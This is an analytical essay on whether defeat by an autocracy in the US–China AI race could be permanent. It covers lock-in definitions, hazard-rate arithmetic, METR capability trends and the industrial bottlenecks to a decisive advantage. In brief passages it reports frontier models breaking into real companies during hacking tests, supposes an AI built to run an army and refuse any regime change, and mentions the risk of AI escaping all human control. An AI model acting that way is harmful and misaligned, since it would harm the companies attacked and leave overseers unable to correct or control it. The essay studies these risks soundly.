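# Whether losing an AI race to an autocracy would be permanent

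## The argument that defeat by an autocracy could not be undone

The United States and China are competing to build advanced artificial intelligence, and politicians, executives and journalists usually call the competition a race. A common argument in the American debate for winning it is that defeat by an autocracy (a state whose voters cannot remove their rulers in free and fair elections) might be impossible to reverse, whereas the loser of most political contests can try again. Nearly everyone has China in mind, though the reasoning would apply to any other autocracy with the same technology.

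The United States and China are competing over frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time. As of December 2026, the United States leads, and three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models. China is second, some months behind. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) reports that when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July, independent evaluators ranked it third on a leading capability index, behind two American systems.

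### Reparable damage and final defeat

One objection to racing at all is that a democracy trying to stay ahead has reasons to keep its best systems secret, to monitor its own researchers and citizens for spying, and to leave decisions about very powerful AI to a few officials and executives. If it does enough of this, it loses what it set out to defend, whoever builds the better AI. Vox's *The one question everyone should be asking after OpenAI’s deal* (2026) warned in March, just after OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon, that a country racing against a surveillance state may come to resemble one.

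A mild form of secrecy already exists in the United States. On 4 August the White House called in the largest American AI companies to review a framework, which Cain describes as largely classified, that would give the government 30 days to examine new models before the public sees them. Participation is voluntary, and the government had a decent reason to examine the models, because OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed that their systems broke into real companies during tests of hacking skill. Still, secrecy makes the rules hard for voters to judge.

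Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is among those who most want democracies to stay ahead, but he concedes much of this. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that democracies normally have safeguards that keep their armies and intelligence services from turning on their own people, but that AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around these safeguards. He compares an AI-armed democracy to an immune system, which protects the body and sometimes attacks it. His rule is that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". This rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home but permits autonomous weapons, with guardrails.

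The usual reply to the objection is that defeat by an autocracy might last longer than the damage a democracy does to itself. A democracy that overreaches may still have elections, courts and newspapers, so a later government can repeal a surveillance law and open the files. Defeat by an autocracy might leave nobody able to reverse it. If that is right, even a small chance of defeat can outweigh a good deal of certain damage at home. In a made-up example, a 2% chance of a thousand bad years has the same expected harm as twenty equally bad years that are certain. Amodei takes roughly this position. He would arm democracies "carefully and within limits", accepts some risk of abuse, and treats preventing a worldwide dictatorship as one of the highest priorities.

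The contrast assumes that the damage at home would stay reparable, though its defenders rarely say so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects the foundations of democracy to stop working by default, because states with advanced AI will no longer need large numbers of people to run the economy, fight or carry out orders. A democratic government that used AI to escape accountability to its voters would be as protected from revolt as an autocracy. The loss of democracy at home might then be permanent too, and the question becomes whether that or defeat by an autocracy is more likely.

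### The five premises

"Defeat would be final" is a bundle of claims, and it helps to number them.

1. An autocracy gains a decisive lead. It has to be large enough to give one state superiority over all the others, which is a good deal more than having the best model for half a year.
2. Its rivals can neither catch up nor deter it. If they can do either, the lead is a bad period that ends, or a danger that they can live with.
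3. It uses its position to subordinate them. A dominant state might instead take what it wants in its own region and leave distant countries mostly alone.
4. No revolt, coup or succession crisis ends it at home. Many powerful autocracies have fallen from within, with no foreign army involved.
5. Its aims do not drift. A regime could survive for centuries and still come to want different things, including a looser grip on everyone else.

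All five have to hold, so the probability of a final defeat is a product:

P(final defeat) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

where each p is the chance that a premise holds given that the ones before it do. Someone who gives every premise 80% ends up at about 33%. Someone who gives every premise 50% ends up at about 3%. These numbers are only illustrations, and it would be a mistake to treat the premises as five separate coin tosses. AI good enough to disarm every foreign rival might well be good enough to find every plotter at home too, so that premise 4 becomes much more likely once premises 1 and 2 are true. Much of the disagreement about permanence is really about how far one very capable technology would carry all the premises at once.

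### How its advocates put it

The case for premises 1 and 2 usually rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next, better AI. This is no longer purely speculative. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), it is the main reason AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026.

Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column of 17 September, draws on Chris Brose, the president of the defence technology firm Anduril, to argue that a lead in AI is harder to overcome than a lead in missiles. If the Soviet Union pulled ahead in missiles during the Cold War, the United States could close the gap by building missiles faster. Better AI, however, builds better AI, so the country in front also improves faster. Brose speaks of "losing a lead that is never recoverable", one of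 the plainest public statements that the loss would be permanent. The argument depends on the leader's advantage in speed continuing to grow, or at least not running out. A follower who improves at the same pace stays the same number of months behind but is not shut out for good.

Brose's claim covers catching up and little else. Amodei's January essay goes further, although he says that he does not mean to convey "certainty or even likelihood". He asks the reader to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. If one country's military owned this and no other country had anything equivalent, he finds it hard to see how the others could defend themselves, and he compares the contest to a war between humans and mice. He then lists four tools that such an owner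 could use, against foreigners or its own citizens:

- Fully autonomous weapons. Swarms of millions or billions of armed drones could defeat any army, and could also follow every citizen around.
- AI surveillance. A powerful enough system could break into most computers, read the world's electronic communications and draw up a list of everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so.
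- AI propaganda. A personal AI agent that has known someone for years could shape all of that person's opinions.
- Strategic decision-making. A "virtual Bismarck" could advise the ruler on diplomacy, war and research, and on how best to use the other three tools.

Present-day autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei argues that AI would remove this limit, and he warns of "a totalitarian state from which they can't escape" (premise 4). On premise 2, he is not sure that nuclear weapons would deter a country of geniuses, which might find ways to track submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches. He also thinks that defences against drones, hacking and propaganda would require AI about as powerful as the attacker's, so they would still depend on who leads in AI. He does not take up premise 5 in this discussion, which leaves open the possibility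 that an inescapable state might still change course.

One of Amodei's points fits the race argument badly. He thinks that even if several powers had strong AI and none could overpower the rest, each could still repress its own people and be very hard to overthrow, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. An autocracy could then be permanent without any victory abroad, so premises 1 to 3 would not be needed. An American lead would also do nothing by itself for people living under an autocracy whose AI is second best but good enough to keep them under control.

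By September Amodei was mainly arguing for a slowdown, with outside evaluators inside the AI companies and coordination first among democracies and then worldwide. One reason was alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably pursue the aims its makers intend. But he wanted democracies to slow down only by as much as they are ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and then criticises his passage on China, which says that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if the projects avoided those risks, Amodei says, they would "be in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for instance with AI-driven drones. He thus asserts premises 1 and 2, and that the means to carry out premise 3 would exist. He does not say how long the domination would last.

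Amodei's company, Anthropic, is more cautious about calling a defeat permanent. Its policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, objects to the word "race" because it can "give the false impression that there is a finish line". It prefers to describe a continuing contest for advantage over who shapes the rules and norms of a world with AI. That is hard to square with a defeat nobody can undo, and the paper's scenarios are accordingly less dramatic than Amodei's essay. In the good scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 and the lead is growing. In the detailed version of the bad one, Chinese models are still a few months behind, but China puts them to use faster, sells them cheaply abroad and gets deeper into other countries' computer networks. Washington would not welcome any of this, but hardly any of it looks irreversible.

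The paper does describe how a lead could last, through compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) used to train and run AI. Developers with more compute can run more experiments and find better methods, and their better models then help to build the next ones. American companies design the best chips, and US export controls limit the sale of those chips and chip-making equipment to China. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chip-making tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic says Chinese companies get around the limits by smuggling chips and by renting computing power in foreign data centres, which is allowed because the law covers chip sales but not remote use. It says they also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one to copy its abilities. Anthropic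 wants the government to close these routes and to promote American AI abroad.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, gave the shortest version of the argument at an event held by the conservative outlet Breitbart on 8 September, when he said "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). A longer account in Chinese, 华侨网's *贝森特：如果美国AI输给中国，其他一切都白搭了* (2026), reports that he had been asked how the country could go on building data centres when so many towns object to them. He answered that even a $1.5 trillion defence budget would not matter if China pulled ahead in AI. In June he had already called China getting ahead the country's biggest AI risk (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). He did not explain in the September remarks why a defeat would be permanent.

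Other claims sound equally final but seem to refer to a shorter period. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *AI is America’s strategic asset China plans to dominate* warns that "falling behind may mean never catching up", but also that America would not regain its dominance "in our lifetimes". According to AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a hearing that the winner would probably win "the 21st century". A lifetime or a century is a terribly long time to be dominated, but empires have held power for that long without AI.

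### What the speakers stand to gain

Several of these people have a financial interest in the argument. Anthropic sells frontier AI, including to American defence and intelligence agencies, and the policies it asks for would hold back its Chinese competitors and help to sell American models abroad. An opinion article in The Daily Wire accuses the company of using real geopolitical risks to justify regulation that would entrench its own position. In his introduction to an interview with Brose, *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century*, Douthat (2026) notes that Anduril builds autonomous weapons for the US military. A government that fears losing an AI arms race is a better customer for the company. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the wider pattern, starting with Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI. Wang attended Donald Trump's inauguration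 and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win "the AI War".

Bessent's interest is political, since his government wants the data centres built. Such interests do not make the argument wrong. Amodei ranks AI companies among the dangers, and Mowshowitz, who dismisses much of Amodei's essay, fully agrees with him about keeping chips from China. But these interests are a reason to examine each premise rather than accept it on the authority of people who build the technology.

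### The main sceptical positions

Critics of the race argument disagree with it in quite different places.

- Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, question how real the race is and think that the preoccupation with who is winning it leaves basic questions unasked.
- Bauschard, who accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, wants to know what the lead would be in, how big it would be and how long it would last, since drones also take factories, minerals and energy.
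- McDonald, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, holds that using AI at scale matters far more than having the most powerful model.
- Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing along other lines of progress, partly because of industry constraints and partly because of Beijing's priorities.
- Chang Che, in *There Is No A.I. “Race”*, a New Yorker essay, points out that the first to innovate is rarely the one who wins.
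- The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* rejects the zero-sum belief that whoever first reaches something like human-level general AI wins.
- Current Affairs fears that Amodei's plan for an alliance of democracies would split the world into two armed blocs and make a third world war more likely.
- Mowshowitz disputes the moral picture, remarking that the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others is presumably the United States.

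## What would count as losing, and what would count as permanent

People who warn about losing the AI race can mean anything from second place in a ranking to foreign rule, and the loss they call permanent might last forty years or forever. Some Chinese warnings are just as vague. *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* (Zhou, 2026) reports on a Chinese academic who thinks China must not lose. The academic fears a decline in Chinese power that could shift leverage over Taiwan. China would still be a very large country with nuclear weapons after such a decline, though "knockout" suggests that the loser is out for good.

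### Five kinds of losing

The mildest kind of losing is having the second-best models, which can happen even if none of the five premises holds. China is in this position now. The China analyst Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, describes himself as a sceptic "only of the decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority for one actor to impose its will on all others. He sees no race with a clear end point, but he still wants the United States to build more power plants, revive its manufacturing and get companies and workers to use AI. So a person can reject premise 1 and still care about losing in a weaker sense.

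A country can also fall behind economically, even with the best models in the world. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre list four contests to win (inventing AI, putting it to military use, spreading it through the economy and supplying it to other countries) and one to avoid, a race to cut corners on safety. They think the United States may be narrowly ahead in the first and is much weaker in the rest. For example, China installs more industrial robots than any other country and has begun to run factories without human workers. This kind of loss does not require a decisive lead either. It would last only if the country behind could not catch up, which is half of premise 2. China was far poorer than the United States in 1980, so economic gaps can close.

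David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, was talking about dependence on foreign AI when he said, "If 80 percent uses Chinese tech, that's losing". According to an opinion article in the Daily Caller (2025), such dependence could put Chinese companies at the top of the world economy and give Beijing power over how news feeds rank information and how surveillance systems identify threats. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, adds the moral worry that the makers of AI will also give it its ethical character, and that AI will mediate more and more of what people experience.

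Europe briefly felt its dependence on American AI in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, only days after their release. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes alarmed politicians across the continent, several of whom said that a foreign government could now cut their countries off. The damage was small. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (AI Frontiers, 2026) explains that a comparable OpenAI model stayed available, open-source alternatives were only months behind, and European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their public services. The US government had lifted the controls by 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

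In that case, a democracy cut off its allies. An autocracy in the lead could do the same to countries it likes less, and the harm would be much greater if the cut-off lasted and the alternatives were years behind. The supplier could do this without a decisive lead, as long as its customers had no good substitute and it was somewhat willing to use their dependence against them (a weak form of premise 3). Customers are harder to cut off if they run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers. China has released many of these, though Anthropic says Chinese companies now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves.

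Military coercion is the first kind of losing that requires premise 1 to hold, at least for a time and in some area of warfare. Bauschard's objection that a lead in models does not supply factories is fair for drones and missiles, but hacking needs much less industry. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. A lead of a few months might be enough. But coercion also requires deterrence to fail, which is the other half of premise 2, and the stronger state to want something from the weaker one. It does not require premises 4 or 5. The threat could pass in two years, but territory lost in the meantime might not be recovered.

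Only foreign rule requires the first three premises to hold in full, and even foreign rule comes in degrees. During the Cold War, Finland deferred to Moscow in foreign policy but kept its elections, whereas East Germany had Soviet troops and a communist dictatorship. For foreign rule to be permanent, premises 4 and 5 must also hold, or something else must make up for their failure.

### Decades, centuries or indefinitely

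Soviet control of eastern Europe lasted a little over forty years, and many people who saw it begin also saw it end. A domination that lasted for centuries would outlast everyone who remembered life before it. An indefinite domination would have no foreseeable end as long as civilisation survived.

Writers set different thresholds for permanence. The careers charity 80,000 Hours calls a totalitarian regime stable if it stays in power for centuries or millennia. Using a calculation it describes as highly simplified, it puts the chance of this over roughly the next century at below 1%. It also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) is concerned with periods of millions of years or more.

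The case for racing depends heavily on how long domination would last. At a 2% chance of defeat, fifty years of domination count as one expected year, and a million years count as 20,000. The argument that even a small risk of defeat outweighs nearly everything else holds only if domination would last something like a million years. A democracy could reasonably weigh one expected year of domination against the harm it does to itself by racing.

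### Two definitions of lock-in

The usual word for permanence in this literature is lock-in. The philosopher Toby Ord uses it for a situation in which key aspects of a civilisation's future "are almost impossible to change". One of the possible catastrophes in *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) is an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation survives but in a terrible form with little or no value.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it by uncertainty instead. Some important feature of the long-run future is locked in at a certain moment if

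- before that moment, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and
- after it, the uncertainty is much smaller, because far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial probability.

The probabilities here are those an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours and learning how they usually turn out.

They reject Ord's definition because "impossible to change" leaves open who is trying to make the change. Suppose a regime puts an AI in charge of its army and builds the AI to dislike any change of regime. Change is easy in one sense, because the AI has the power to change everything, but it never will. William MacAskill makes a similar complaint in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He says rulers who could alter their society but never do are among the central cases the word should cover. He calls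 the uncertainty definition the best he knows of.

This definition has drawbacks too. Nobody can say how much uncertainty is "notable", and the paper acknowledges that the definition treats a rash decision and the settled view of a thoughtful society alike. It also allows for lock-in where nothing stays the same. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes the global hegemon, the state that sets the terms on which others live. The hegemon's government might change dramatically afterwards in either case, but the long-run future could still depend on which country it was. On this definition, a defeat could lock something in even if the victorious regime fell after eighty years, so premises 4 and 5 would not be strictly necessary. Most people who call defeat final, though, seem to mean simply that the foreign rule would never end.

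### Four regimes that meant to last

Nazi Germany, which Hitler meant to last a thousand years, ended after 12. In 1941 a German who wanted to remove him could do almost nothing, but foreign armies could defeat the regime, and eventually did. On Ord's wording, whether the regime was almost impossible to change depends on whether one asks about the German or the armies. On the other definition it was not locked in, because the war was still undecided and Europe's long-run future was wide open. A tyranny can do permanent damage without being permanent itself. In its 12 years, the regime destroyed most of Jewish life in central and eastern Europe, which no later government could restore.

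The Soviet Union lasted 74 years, counting from the revolution of 1917. Ordinary citizens could hardly change the system, but the general secretary of the Communist Party could, and Mikhail Gorbachev did. On one reading of Ord's definition, the system was never locked in, because one man always had the power to change it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would ask how likely it was that someone would become general secretary and use that power. This seems the better question, even if few people in 1980 would have answered it well.

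Three generations of one family have ruled North Korea since its founding in 1948. It is probably the best current example of a state that its people cannot change. Still, it could collapse, reform or unite with the South in the next few centuries. Its 78 years of survival are weak evidence about the next thousand, so its record alone is no reason to call its long-run future settled.

Anyone who claims that an autocracy would be permanent needs to specify whether they mean the ruling family or party, its aims, or only the absence of elections. In imperial China, the form of government far outlasted any ruling family. Emperors ruled for more than two thousand years, with long periods of division, from 221 BC until the system ended in 1912. The last dynasty, the Qing, ruled for 268 of those years.

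These cases also show that a regime can survive at home without dominating abroad. The Soviet Union lost eastern Europe in 1989 but lasted two more years, and North Korea has lasted without dominating any other country. Foreign dominance can in turn outlast the regime that held it. Chinese states ruled what is now northern Vietnam for most of a thousand years, until the tenth century, and when the Han dynasty fell in 220, the next rulers of southern China kept the territory. People living under foreign rule care about how long the dominance lasts, and a coup in the distant capital may not end it. 80,000 Hours likewise treats domination and entrenchment as separate steps, and suspects that lasting totalitarian influence is most likely to come from a regime that entrenches itself in one great power without conquering the rest.

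### Yearly risks and long lives

A hazard rate is the chance that a regime or arrangement ends in a given year, if it has lasted until then. Take an imaginary autocracy with these yearly risks, all of them invented:

- 2% from coups
- 1% from revolt
- 1% from foreign rivals
- 0.5% from changing aims

Together they come to 4.5%. (Adding them up slightly overstates the total, which is nearer 4.4%, but the difference hardly matters.) If the yearly risk h stays the same, the chance of lasting n years is

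(1 − h)ⁿ

With h at 4.5%, this falls to one half after about 15 years. Dividing 70 by the percentage is a quick way to get the same answer. The table shows what happens as the autocracy gets rid of its risks.

| Risks that remain | Total per year | Even chance of lasting | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 4.5% | 15 years | practically zero |
| Foreign rivals and changing aims | 1.5% | 46 years | less than one in a million |
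| Changing aims only | 0.5% | 138 years | 0.7% |
| Almost none | 0.007% | about 10,000 years | 93% |

Eliminating coups and revolts removes two-thirds of the risk, but the autocracy still has only an even chance of reaching its 46th year. If it also defeats every foreign rival, gradual changes in its own aims will more likely than not end it, or turn it into something else, within 150 years. To have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, it must reduce its total risk to about 0.007% a year, roughly a seventieth of the risk from changing aims alone here. Permanence therefore requires it to eliminate nearly every source of change, not just reduce the largest ones.

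This calculation holds the yearly risk constant, but a regime could use each quiet decade to make the next one safer. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government are first secure for 10 years and use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. They therefore do not need the technology for permanent rule when they take power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who argue that advanced AI would make indefinite stability feasible, also expect that a regime could build up that stability in steps.

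How long the leaders can stay in power this way depends on how reliable each stage is. Suppose they have an 80% chance of surviving each one (again an invented figure). Their chance of still being in power falls to about half after three stages, or 70 years. If the figure is 95%, it falls to about half after 13 stages, or about 80,000 years. But the thirteenth stage alone lasts about 41,000 years, and a 95% chance of surviving it implies a risk of roughly one in 800,000 per year. The leaders can start with a fragile regime, as long as they keep making it safer at each stage.

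## Whether a lead in AI becomes a decisive advantage

An autocracy has to gain rule over the world before it can secure that rule in stages, and under premise 1, a lead in AI could give it the means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A country could have such an advantage and never use it. A country that could defeat its strongest rival, but would come out of the war too weak to face anyone else, does not have one.

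People who want to win the race usually use different terms from Bostrom's. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites Amodei's "robust military superiority" and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner's "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats these as equivalent to Bostrom's term, but they seem weaker. The United States had robust military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and by Mateusz's account it failed in all three. Iraq is arguable, since Saddam Hussein did fall. One reason for these failures was that there were things the United States would not do to win. Mateusz asks whether a country could impose its values on others "with acceptable moral costs", and an autocracy with fewer moral limits would need a smaller advantage.

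### From better models to world power

The argument that a lead in AI would produce such an advantage has four steps:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. The country with the best AI therefore improves faster than its rivals, and its lead widens.
3. It uses the extra research to build better weapons, break into computer networks and expand its industry.
4. Its rivals can no longer resist, whether or not it attacks them.

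Step 1 has already begun. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, and Anthropic gave it considerable access. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from going further. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

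The doubling in the speed of AI progress may not lead to an explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The second stage is the doubtful one, because AI research needs experiments, and extra researchers add little without enough compute to run them. Davidson thinks the twofold speed-up rules out the strictest version of this worry, since progress accelerated even though the growth of compute had not. But compute could still become the limit later, and he says whether progress will keep accelerating "could go either way". Even if it does not, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two or three times faster.

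All this evidence comes from an American company with many chips. An autocracy that took the lead with less compute would presumably reach the limit in the second stage sooner.

### When a lead widens

Step 2 does not follow automatically from step 1, because the follower's AI speeds up research too. Let A be the leader's capability and B the follower's. If both grow exponentially at the same rate g, the growth cancels out:

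A(t) / B(t) = A₀eᵍᵗ / B₀eᵍᵗ = A₀ / B₀

If two economies grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio of their sizes stays constant. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), also by Davidson, gives the example of an economy that starts eight times the size of another and is still eight times its size after a century.

The result changes if growth itself accelerates. The essay uses the equation

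Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

in which the growth rate at any moment is k times Y, so whoever is bigger also grows faster. Take a leader that is twice as big as the follower and starts out growing at 10% a year, while the follower grows at 5% (these numbers are invented). After five years the leader is three times as big, after eight years six times, and after nine years eleven times. In the tenth year the formula gives infinite output, so something has to slow the leader down before then.

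In this example, the follower stays exactly ten years behind, but its relative position collapses because the leader makes more progress each year than the year before. So if progress is accelerating, a follower can be in serious trouble even if its lag in time never grows.

Copying narrows the lead. If the leader is ten times ahead and the follower, by imitating, halves the number of doublings between them each year, the ratio falls to about 3.2 after one year and 1.8 after two. The lead grows only while acceleration adds to it faster than copying reduces it.

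### What a lead of six months is worth

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, put a number on the pace. They measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. On METR's largely software tasks, this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. If leader and follower are on the same trend, a lag of L months makes the leader's time horizon longer by a factor of

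2^(L / 3.6)

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR (2026) earlier estimated a long-run doubling time of 196 days, which gives much smaller factors.

| Lag | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | about 3 | about 2 |
| 12 months | about 10 | under 4 |
| 24 months | about 100 | about 13 |

The trend has held up fairly well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That systematic error matters less here because it would affect leader and follower alike and mostly cancel. A 10% error in the doubling time would mean that a leader one year ahead had a time horizon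 between 8 and 13 times the follower's.

None of these factors is a ratio of military power. The best public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's harder tasks, so a model a year behind would manage under three hours. Its owner could still split a long job into short pieces and have people check them, which is slower and more expensive, but not necessarily by a factor of ten. In hacking, the ratio may instead understate the stronger model's advantage. If an attack requires a long chain of steps and the weaker model always fails partway through, only the stronger model can carry it out.

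Multiplying an AI's time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people thirty minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them about two. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

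METR's trend comes mainly from tasks that a computer can check, but a computer can't check decisions in war this way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the metrics that show an acceleration are mostly about programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes training easier. A general who has to guess whether an enemy is bluffing finds out at most once whether the guess was right.

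AI progress on work inside AI companies also looks slower than progress on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with internal data that OpenAI and Google published. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths are 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models handle in real research, and 41 times as long as those Google's models handle. OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles more slowly in real work, a six-month lead gives a smaller advantage than the table suggests.

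### Rivals who are one step behind

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any level of AI capability would give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone with a weaker system, including one that is only slightly weaker. People who favour racing seem to assume that such a level exists. But the advantage may depend on the size of the gap. An AI that could overwhelm a country with today's technology might not overwhelm one whose AI is nearly as good.

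This seems right as far as it goes, and it weakens a common argument. Amodei's contest between humans and mice assumes that nobody else has anything equivalent to the country of geniuses. We can infer little from it about a contest between two such countries, one of which is somewhat smarter.

The objection is strong if AI progress is steady, but much weaker if AI research is accelerating sharply, because a shorter lead then produces the same gap in levels. If each level takes four months, a gap of fifteen levels requires a lead of five years, which no country has now or looks likely to get. If each level takes two weeks, the same gap requires a lead of about seven months. Fifteen is only the paper's illustration. Nobody knows the real number, or whether it is the same for hacking and for tanks.

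Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have two replies to this. The first is that a large gap is hard to open. They cite an argument that extra compute and data bring diminishing returns, so pushing the frontier forward takes more resources than catching up, and a follower can also steal or imitate the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. They concede that better algorithms might escape the diminishing returns, with each generation of AI finding a more efficient way to train the next.

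They also reply that a decisive advantage requires somebody to stay in control of the AI, and that a very fast and careless build-up makes it more likely that nobody does. This lowers the chance of a permanent autocracy, but mainly by raising the chance of a different catastrophe, in which nobody controls the AI.

Military history does not settle how big the gap must be. In 1991 Iraq had one of the largest armies in the world and Soviet equipment that was perhaps a generation behind, and a coalition led by the United States beat it in about six weeks. A modest technical gap was enough to win the war when combined with better training and complete control of the air. But the coalition did not try to rule Iraq, and when the United States did try, twelve years later, it found ruling the country much harder than defeating its army.

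### Factories, tests and organisations

Step 3 requires turning research into something that can hurt people. Every way of doing this except hacking takes metal, electricity and time. Even in hacking, which needs little industry, the leading countries have produced few very damaging attacks in wars, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, though that record mostly predates AI that can find software flaws by itself.

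The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but its lead was slow to produce a large arsenal. In the middle of 1947 it had only about 13 bombs, because making the fissile material took a long time even after the scientific problem was solved.

If power depends on factories rather than models, a lead in AI gives a smaller advantage. Davidson estimates in the Forethought essay that once AI can do all human work, the stock of machines, factories and robots might double about once a year, much faster than in the past. At that pace, a six-month lead would make one side's industry only 1.4 times as large as it would otherwise be, and a two-year lead would make it 4 times as large. For task length, the same leads are worth factors of 3 and 100.

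He also works out how fast industry would have to grow for a brief lead to be enough. Suppose a company owns $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before competitors catch up with its AI, while the rest of the world owns $400 trillion. Its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion by the end of the nine months. He would bet against this happening right after AI reaches human level. He later added that it looks more plausible if AI has first improved itself far beyond human level.

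Energy is a similar constraint. Data centres and factories compete for the same electricity, and power stations usually take years to build. Physical testing is another constraint. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and high-energy physics, to speed up less. Most weapons are closer to the second group. Missiles, for example, still need live tests even after thousands of simulations.

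The last bottleneck is how quickly people and organisations can change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they think this bottleneck will limit its effects more than progress in capabilities will. Their example is medicine, where AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their own first trials of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote.

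*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity. Factories could use electric motors from the 1880s but took until about the 1920s to get most of the benefit, because they first had to rearrange their buildings and work. Armies can be at least as slow to reorganise.

An autocracy might overcome some of these obstacles faster than a democracy, because it can waive permits, build power stations over local objections, and order its army to adopt a new system quickly. But an order doesn't ensure that officers will use the system well, and people who fear their superiors tend to report that tests succeeded even when they failed.

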